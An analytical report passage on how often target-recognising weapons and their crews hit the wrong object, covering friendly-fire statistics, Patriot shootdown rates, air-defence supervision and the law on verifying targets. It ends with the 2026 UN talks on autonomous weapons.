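Later in 2026, military officials told CBS News that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*). The count may be accurate, but it came from the people who operated the weapon, and in February a cabinet secretary had announced a success against what was probably a party balloon. An outsider would need the debris or the sensor recordings to check the count.

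Attack drones make the imbalance worse. A piloted drone transmits video until impact, and armies and manufacturers publish the favorable clips. If a drone has no transmitter, its crew may never learn what it struck unless another drone observed the strike. The explosion also tends to destroy the computer that selected the target, so examiners get the best evidence from drones that failed to detonate and harmed nobody.

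A burnt-out civilian car doesn't show how it became a target. Recognition software may have misclassified it as a military vehicle, a tracker may have switched to it from another object, or a pilot may have chosen it. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone crews in and around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians, so deliberate targeting is a real possibility and often the likelier explanation.

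A hypothetical example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose target-recognising drones make 100 attacks, in which 60 hit the right kind of object, 15 hit the wrong kind and 25 hit nothing. The army publishes 30 of its successes, and investigators trace one of the wrong hits to the software. Anyone counting public cases would find one wrong hit in 31, or about 3%, when the true rate is 15 in 75, or 20%.

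Strikes on large objects in the open are easier to check. After the airfield attacks of June 2025, Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters they thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Satellite companies could photograph the burnt bombers, which they can't do for a single van on a road near the front.

Inspecting targets on the ground takes longer and can produce embarrassing results. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO estimated that its pilots had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. Newsweek reported a year later that a US Air Force team had searched the ground and found 14. NATO's official count, which also used pilots' reports and cockpit video, was 93 tanks hit. The right number is probably between 14 and 93, because Serbian decoys could have inflated NATO's count, and Serbian forces had time to tow wrecks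 away before the team arrived.

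## Counts of incidents: how often and from what cause

Investigations of single accidents explain how a weapon hit the wrong thing, but not how often that happens. Calculating an error rate requires a count of incidents and a second count to divide it by, such as flights, engagements or deaths. The largest counts cover fratricide, but most of the shooters in them were people looking through a gunsight, so these counts are only indirect evidence about target profiles.

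### Friendly fire as a share of casualties

Military writers long put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), written for the US Congress after the Gulf War, found a higher share in every case with good data. Much of that data came from medical surveys. In New Georgia and Burma, for example, a battalion doctor named James Hopkins recorded the cause of every casualty in his unit, examined the wounded and interviewed soldiers after the fighting.

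| Survey | Casualties examined | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 91, all deaths | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 17% |

The three Second World War figures cover only attacks by people who believed they were firing at the enemy. The Vietnam figure covers only wounds from four types of weapon that were almost certainly held by American or allied forces, so it is probably too low. The Gulf War figure also includes some weapon malfunctions.

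Counts of friendly fire can rise because detection has improved, even if soldiers make no more mistakes than before. In the Bougainville survey, doctors attributed 15% of all deaths to friendly fire, but 24% of the deaths they autopsied. The autopsies covered only one month, which may have been unusual, but closer examination probably also found cases that the wider survey had missed. In 1991, a quick test could identify friendly hits that earlier armies would have blamed on the enemy, because only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a detectable trace.

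Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the Gulf War, or 24%. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. If they had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that friendly fire in 1991 was no worse than in earlier wars by any absolute measure.

### Causes that overlap

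In direct fire, the shooter aims at something visible. The US Army sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause. Coordination failures accounted for 45%, misidentification for 26% and inexperience for 19%. The cause of the other 10% was unknown.

An analyst who sorts incidents by cause has to choose one even when there were several. For example, a lost gunner may aim at a friendly tank, but he won't fire unless he also fails to recognise it. The analyst could file that incident under navigation or identification.

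Incidents can also be sorted by what would have prevented them. At the National Training Center in California, the US Army fights mock battles in which lasers and sensors record who hits whom. A RAND study of 83 of these battles examined 18 friendly-fire cases. Half could have been avoided if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known the positions of single stray vehicles. In the remaining three cases, an IFF device would have been the only reliable safeguard.

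Even these shares don't separate the causes cleanly, because the same incident can be preventable in more than one way. In one computer simulation of land combat, perfect knowledge of everyone's position eliminated fratricide, and so did perfect identification. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that supporters of each remedy could truthfully claim to prevent 75% of cases, which adds up to more than 100% because some cases are counted twice.

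The counts are fairly firm evidence that misidentification is the main cause of only a minority of ground incidents. It accounts for about a quarter of the wartime cases, and observers at the training centre later blamed it for just over a fifth of the incidents there. Missing information about friendly positions, which this report classes as an input fault, matters at least as much. But none of the Army's categories corresponds to a specification error. A gunner's idea of what an enemy tank looks like isn't written down, so analysts can't check whether it was badly defined.

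Only five of the 28 Gulf War incidents on the Pentagon's list involve weapons that search for a signature: four HARM anti-radiation missiles, two of them only suspected, and the Phalanx gun that fired at USS Missouri's chaff. One HARM lost the Iraqi radar it was homing on, searched for it again and locked on to a nearby American one. The five incidents caused one of the 35 deaths. A Maverick guided missile that malfunctioned in flight killed seven more people, but the list doesn't specify what failed. Most of the other deaths came from tank crews and other soldiers firing at vehicles, often at night or in rain. The 24% is therefore not an error rate for target profiles. The single death doesn't show that target profiles are safe either, because the list doesn't record how often such weapons encountered a friendly radar or ship and didn't attack it.

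### Why nobody expects zero

The Defense Science Board's 1996 study of combat identification estimated that friendly fire has historically caused 10–20% of casualties. It concluded that fratricide "can never be entirely prevented" and that the aim should be a practical minimum for each situation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a goal of zero would probably do harm, since rules strict enough to prevent all friendly fire might let the enemy kill more people than the rules saved.

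That is right for war as a whole, but particular kinds of fratricide can fall to zero for a time. The coalition lost no aircraft to friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's air force posed so little threat that commanders could forbid ground and ship crews to fire at aircraft they had not identified as hostile. The board thought the result might have been very different if Iraqi aircraft had forced commanders to loosen those rules.

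In exercises in the early 1990s, American forces tried letting fighters and missile batteries such as Patriot engage targets in the same airspace. Simulated fratricide exceeded 30% in some cases. The board did not trust the absolute figure, because the arrangement was very complex and the forces had not practised it. That seems fair, but crews also go to war with arrangements they have barely practised, as the crew of USS Gettysburg did in 2024.

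The board also found that ground forces firing at other ground forces cause by far the most friendly-fire casualties in major wars, while attacks on aircraft tend to dominate in operations short of war. An average across major wars is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a no-fly zone or a strait where tensions are high, because much of the fire there comes from air defences.

### Bode and Watts on air defence crews

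*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that have target profiles and that at least 60 states have operated. Bode and Watts chose systems of different ranges from all the leading makers. They deliberately included some that campaigners had considered unproblematic, such as Phalanx, and some that had shot down airliners. They call the entries indicative rather than definite because their sources were public and included sales material, and because makers seldom publish failed tests.

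The case studies were chosen as the most prominent failures: Patriot's attacks on friendly jets in 2003 and the loss of three airliners, Iran Air 655, Ukraine International Airlines 752 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the missile to territory held by pro-Russian separatists. A Buk battery normally has separate radar and command vehicles, but this launcher was apparently working alone in a field. Some experts think its crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport.

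Bode and Watts found that as designers automated more tasks, operators commonly moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it, a job that was both minimal and "impossibly complex". Crews had seconds or minutes to decide, a poor understanding of how the system reached its results, and too little training to challenge them. Several short-range systems in the catalogue can reportedly go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds.

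The cases fit this pattern unevenly. Patriot's computer mislabelled a jet and the crew believed it. The crew of USS Vincennes misread a computer that was right. Bode and Watts think the Iranian launcher was probably in manual mode, but could not establish which mode the Buk was in. They argue that complex systems can lead one crew to trust the machine too much and another to trust it too little. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because it covers opposite mistakes. It is weakest for Flight 17, where the crew's main problem seems to have been missing equipment.

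A larger problem is that failures can't show what causes failure unless they are compared with successes. Suppose crews carry out 1,000 engagements, 900 of them in a hurry, and 1% go wrong whether or not the crew is hurried. Nine of the ten failures will involve a hurried crew. Anyone who studied only those ten would probably blame the hurry, though it made no difference. The Patriot failures of 2003, for example, need to be compared with the nine real missiles that Patriot crews engaged that year, using much the same software and training.

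The closest the study comes to a comparison is USS Sides, which tracked the same airliner as Vincennes and held fire. Sides was a simpler ship without Aegis, and the difference might be because its crew had a clearer picture, or just as plausibly because Vincennes was also fighting gunboats at the time. Bode and Watts make a good case that supervising these systems is harder than it looks, but their evidence can't show how often supervisors fail, or whether they fail more often than crews with less automation.

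### Two shootdowns, five rates

The same incidents can look rare or common depending on the denominator. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, during what SpaceNews describes as 30 days of major combat. If all 60 or so batteries had been switched on throughout, that would be two shootdowns in about 1,800 battery-days, or 43,200 battery-hours.

| Denominator | Total | Rate of mistaken shootdowns |
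|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Days of battery operation | 1,800 | 1 every 900 days |
| Hours of battery operation | 43,200 | 1 every 21,600 hours |
| Every flight paired with every battery | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

The totals for days and hours are too high, because batteries moved, broke down and arrived late. The bottom row is an upper limit, since no flight passed all 60 batteries. But even large corrections would leave an enormous gap between the top and bottom rows.

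Each rate has a different use. The share of engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put at 18%, shows how often a commander's decision to launch is a mistake. The rate per flight is closer to an airman's risk, and the rate per hour can help in deciding how long to leave a weapon switched on. On these figures, a single battery would run for nearly two and a half years between shootdowns, but 60 batteries together would produce one every 15 days.

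Judging the target profile itself requires the false alarm probability. Its denominator is the number of friendly aircraft that each battery tracked and classified, which no public account gives.

People tend to choose the denominator that suits them. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* quotes an Army officer who counted more than 15,800 flights over Iraq by mid-April and claimed "99.8 percent success". His percentage understates the success rate, because a 0.2% failure rate would mean about 32 aircraft, while two aircraft in 15,800 flights is about 0.013%. His total is also well under half of the 41,000 flights in the Defense Science Board's later review, so "per flight" can mean different things in the same war.

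The 1991 friendly fire deaths also look large or small depending on the comparison. The 35 Americans killed by friendly fire were 24% of American combat deaths, but they equal less than 0.2% of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the comparison with enemy losses suited a war between equals, in which relative losses help decide who wins. For a war the United States was nearly certain to win, it preferred the share of American casualties, because the open question was how many casualties the United States would suffer.

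### Newer records and learned profiles

Newer compilations can add cases quickly, but their labels need checking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* covers the loss of the British Tornado in 2003. The entry attributes the launch to the US Air Force, although an Army battery fired the missile. An automatic classifier labelled the AI as the main cause and filed the case under "Lack of capability or robustness". The British inquiry also blamed a failed transponder, missing codes, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. A count based only on the labels would omit these other causes, though the entry links to press reports that describe some of them.

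Recent losses are hard to classify for a different reason. Of the recent American losses to friendly or allied fire described earlier, only the jet that USS Gettysburg hit in December 2024 has a published investigation, so it is the only one that can be reliably classified by cause.

These gaps are worst for learned profiles. Almost all the failures that investigators have explained in detail involved people, hand-written rules or older seekers, because armies have only recently begun using attack drones with trained recognisers. The few public cases, such as the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, include no confirmed recognition errors. This doesn't show that the error rate is low, because armies don't publish how often their drones choose a target or how many civilian vehicles they pass without attacking.

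The surroundings also differ. Patriot classifies aircraft in the sky, while an attack drone may search a road full of cars. Investigators nearly always look into the loss of an airliner but seldom the loss of a van near the front. If one type of profile had more recorded accidents than the other, the reason could be where armies use it, how often they switch it on or who investigates afterwards.

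A fair comparison would test both profiles on the same kinds of objects in the same conditions and count the errors. If a hand-written profile accepts one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and a learned one accepts two, testers would need to show each profile about 23,500 separate vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Aircraft could collect samples of that size by carrying both seekers over ordinary traffic without releasing a weapon.

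## Whether a sensor match can satisfy the law

The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate for weapons. It regulates what attackers do to check a target beforehand. How carefully they check can therefore determine whether an attack is lawful, regardless of whether it hits the right object.

### The duty to verify a target

The main rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is military and is neither civilian nor under special protection, as ambulances are. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A ship's crew with 20 seconds before impact can check much less than a staff planning tomorrow's strike, so the rule requires less of the crew.

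The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they are parties.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A signature can be good evidence for the first condition when the object is military by nature, as a warship is, because its shape normally indicates its legal status. The second condition depends on the state of the battle, which seekers don't measure.

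Signatures are much weaker evidence for other objects. The ICRC gives the examples of a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The bridge produces the same radar return before, during and after the crossing, so a weapon that identifies it by shape relies on what its user knew at launch, which may no longer be true. The protocol also requires that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes be presumed civilian. A profile applies that presumption only if its designers set a strict enough threshold for a match.

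Sensor signatures work worst for people, because a person's legal status can depend on motive. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for his own gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A camera could record the same movements in both cases.

### An ambulance on a troop carrier's chassis

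The American M113 is a tracked, armoured troop carrier that several armies also use as an ambulance. The two versions have much the same hull, engine and tracks. A troop carrier is a military objective by nature. An ambulance belonging to the same army is protected unless its crew uses it to harm the enemy and, normally, ignores a warning to stop.

Suppose an enemy brigade has 45 carriers and five ambulances of this type in a valley, and an attacker's munitions recognise the chassis by heat and outline. If the profile accepts 80% of each version, it accepts 36 carriers and four ambulances, a specification error that makes one accepted vehicle in ten an ambulance.

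This case is harder than the school bus case because two common safeguards don't help. Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature doesn't change the profile, which already describes a military vehicle. Keeping the weapon away from civilians doesn't protect army medics, who travel with the troops.

### The ICRC would settle the question before launch

The ICRC argues that when users activate an autonomous weapon, they must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike, whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC reasons that each strike is an attack that starts at activation, because after that no person chooses the target, and only people can make legal judgements. It finds support in the rules on landmines, some of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the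 mine.

Users could make such a judgement only if few outcomes were possible. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that lets autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would also restrict the area, duration and number of strikes, and require supervision by someone who can intervene. It would ban weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

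If a user activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles nearby could foreseeably trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate, and so unlawful. The same reasoning should apply when an ambulance could foreseeably trigger the weapon. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the user doesn't know what else matches the target profile. This is a demanding standard for current weapons, because few published trials report what else a seeker would have accepted as a target.

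Limiting the area would help less here than it usually does. In the search model described earlier, a smaller area contains fewer look-alikes. But these ambulances move with the carriers, so a tight boundary around the brigade would still contain about the same proportion of ambulances.

A duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful would, if taken literally, rule out almost every weapon with a sensor, since no false alarm probability is zero. The ICRC softens this with words such as "reasonably foreseeable" and "reasonably satisfied", but doesn't specify how rare a wrong match must be. One ambulance in every ten vehicles accepted as targets is plainly too many and one in 10,000 might be acceptable, but the paper gives little guidance on the rates in between.

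The ICRC makes a point about alternatives that is easier to apply. Using an autonomous weapon, it holds, cannot excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a drone with a video link could reach the valley and show its pilot a red cross on a vehicle's side, the rules may require the commander to send the drone.

### Sari would keep the duty open until the weapon finds its object

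Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disagrees about timing. He argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object selected for attack, so nobody can fully meet it until someone or something has identified that target. When a user activates a weapon that searches for a class of vehicle, they know only the class.

Sari starts from NATO doctrine, in which staff select targets through a long process of repeatedly narrowing a pool of candidates. An autonomous weapon performs only some of the last steps, after people have chosen the category of target. Sari therefore thinks it misleading to describe selection as fully automated, and would define these weapons by how operator and machine divide the work.

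He breaks verification into four elements. Only the left-hand column of the table below is his. The rest applies his elements to the ambulance.

| Element | What it involves here | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Finding out which vehicles share the chassis and where the ambulances travel | Staff before launch, with the seeker adding a reading of each vehicle |
| Reliability assessment | Judging how far to trust the intelligence and the seeker, for example at night | Mostly staff, using trial results |
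| Legal characterisation | Concluding that the carriers are military objectives and the ambulances are protected | People, for each class of vehicle |
| Individuation of the target | Establishing which of these the vehicle ahead is | The weapon, after launch |

Sari then compares two configurations modelled on real systems to map which elements fall to the operator and which to the machine. This division can vary widely, as weapons described earlier show. A Phalanx crew knows what ships and aircraft are around it and can stop the gun. A Harpy crew may launch without knowing where any enemy radar is, so the drone has to match a description to an individual object.

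His argument also affects the rule against disproportionate attacks, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Users can make that comparison only after verifying that the target is military, so if they can't finish verifying when they activate the weapon, they can't finish the comparison then either.

Sari has the better account of what the treaty protects, which is the vehicle the munition hits. The ICRC's argument is partly circular, because it requires the whole assessment to be made before activation on the ground that people can't make it later. But the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because the ICRC also insists on a continuing duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and accepts that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution.

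Sari's view leaves two options: either a person stays involved until the weapon has found its object, or the machine performs part of the verification. The second option is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people cannot delegate legal judgements to machines. It also fails on factual grounds in the ambulance case. The munition would check the vehicle against a heat and outline that ambulances and carriers share, so a match would not show which of the two it had found.

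### Article 36 would ban profiles that users cannot understand

The British organisation Article 36 wants to prohibit target profiles that represent people, as well as profiles that users cannot understand. It is concerned that a commander can't predict what a weapon will hit without knowing what the weapon treats as a target.

A readable target profile would make it easier to foresee that a weapon might attack an ambulance. If the rule is "tracked, about five metres long, hot at the front", any officer who knows the enemy's vehicles can work out that an M113 ambulance fits. If the weapon used a trained network instead, the officer couldn't tell from the software whether the network had learned to detect a red cross, a machine gun or the mud around the tracks.

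However, a readable rule can be less accurate than an opaque one. A network trained on many pictures of both versions might spare most of the ambulances, while a simple threshold would hit them at the same rate as carriers. A strict ban on opaque profiles could then force an army to use the weapon that hits more ambulances. But in the laboratory tests described earlier, some networks that scored almost equally on familiar images scored very differently at a new angle, so good results in one place are weak evidence for another.

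A sensible compromise is to require that users can predict, from tests in similar conditions, what the weapon will accept as a target, but not that they understand its internal calculations. Few missile crews today could explain the mathematics of their seekers. The ICRC's wording is stricter, since under it users must also be able to explain the weapon's effects.

A change to the profile would require new tests. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the legal review when a modification alters how a weapon selects targets. Some updates to a missile's threat library should count as such modifications.

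### The United States holds that existing law is enough

The United States argues in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual that the law of war binds people, not weapons. In this view, a missile doesn't have to determine whether a vehicle is a military objective, but the commander must use the missile in a way that complies with the law, given what he knows about the vehicles and the missile. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

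In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the United States argued that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. It said weapons can destroy themselves when they find no target, software can help commanders notice civilians, and a seeker that homes precisely on a vehicle needs less explosive than a barrage. It also said machines can reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence, because an army can risk losing a robot while waiting for better evidence.

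These arguments are reasonable. The Patriot crew in 2003, for example, fired because they thought they were about to die. In the ambulance case, a guided munition would at least do less damage to the surroundings than shelling the whole valley. But the claim that autonomy reduces mistakes depends on comparing error rates, which armies haven't published. It also holds only if the weapon measures something that distinguishes the ambulance from the other version of the vehicle, because greater precision only makes the weapon more likely to hit the target it has selected, even if that target is the ambulance.

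In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles based on existing law. Russia takes a similar view of the law. Its delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions and that autonomy had "big advantages". The delegate also wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The meeting is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

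American policy goes further than the minimum. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

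The directive doesn't limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, or ban them from targeting people. It exempts some defensive weapons supervised by an operator from senior review, but only if they target objects. The ambulance's protection would therefore depend heavily on what the reviewers asked. They could reasonably demand a trial with both versions of the M113, but the directive doesn't specifically require one.

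The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, so the 2023 wording may change. American officials rely on the wording about human judgement when they argue that a new treaty is unnecessary, so a change to it would matter a good deal.

### Emblems that sensors can read

Another proposal is to mark protected vehicles so that weapons can recognise them. An annex to Additional Protocol I, amended in 1993, already allows medical services to make the red cross from materials that technical sensors can detect, and recommends black primer under the red paint so that the cross shows up on infrared instruments. It also provides for flashing blue lights, radio signals and radar transponder codes for medical transport.

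In 2018 the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed software that makes a weapon hold fire when it recognises a protected symbol. They called it "minimally just AI" because it would prevent some clearly unlawful attacks without trying to decide which attacks are right.

If all five ambulances in the valley carried the emblem, and the munition's software recognised it on 90% of them, the expected number of ambulances accepted as targets would fall from four to 0.4, or about 1% of accepted vehicles. The emblem provides information that heat and outline do not, much as IFF does for aircraft.

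Emblem recognition has the same weakness as IFF. A recognised emblem is a reason to hold fire, but failing to detect one is not evidence that the vehicle is a troop carrier, because mud, damage or a bad angle can hide it. Armies also sometimes cover the emblem for camouflage, and crews who believe the enemy hunts ambulances have an even stronger reason to do so. If half the ambulances in the valley were unmarked, the munition would accept 2.2 ambulances on average, nearly 6% of accepted vehicles, so an officer relying on the 1% figure would greatly underestimate the risk to them.

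An enemy can also misuse a safeguard that spares vehicles marked with a red cross. Painting red crosses on troop carriers violates the law, but it may save the carriers. After a few such cases, the attacker would be tempted to switch the safeguard off. A coded radio beacon is harder to copy than paint, but both sides would have to trust whoever issues the codes. A beacon also reveals the ambulance's position to an enemy who wants to attack it.

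Recognising special emblems would not protect a tractor or a family car, which have none, so unmarked vehicles would still need checking. Emblem recognition is still worth adding, because hospitals and ambulances are among the worst things to hit by mistake, and a weapon that already carries a camera could recognise many emblems at little extra cost.

### The rolling text and the September report

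Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

The 5 June 2026 version of the rolling text, as Sari quotes it, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. A manufacturer could argue that a munition falls outside this description if a person has set it to look for M113s, because the munition then doesn't "select" anything. An earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, ruled out that argument by stating that a weapon still counts when an operator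 sets the parameters of its targets.

The December version also prohibited using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It recommended limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and told states to restrict use to "military objects", a vague term that might include a requisitioned bus.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty and praised its provisions on testing, predictability and human control. But it objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited the weapons to military objectives by nature, and it proposed wording for both. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and in particular to keep the paragraph on human control.

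When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he did not list either of the ICRC's additions among the main changes, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

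On 4 September the chair recorded how the group understood its definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that understanding, the definition depends on what a weapon can do rather than what its makers built it for. A weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it determines which members to attack. A "specific group of targets", by contrast, is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

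A munition that searches the valley for any M113 falls within the definition. One sent against a column that an officer has identified is treated differently, even if the column includes an ambulance. The distinction is still useful because an officer who has looked at the column has had some chance to notice the ambulance's red cross.

The experts adopted their report by consensus that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. Consensus was possible partly because the text is not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations, that its references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing law, and that these references don't require constant direct control. Austria said the result was well below its expectations but wanted to use it as the basis for a treaty.

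### The decision of November 2026

The report then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the convention. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 21 November governments agreed to start work on international rules, aiming to finish by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Most states favoured a binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

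The decision changes nothing yet for a commander with a munition that recognises the M113. If his state has joined Additional Protocol I, Article 57 already requires him to do everything feasible to find out whether there are ambulances in the valley. Negotiators have until 2028 to agree on whether he may launch the munition if he can't find out.
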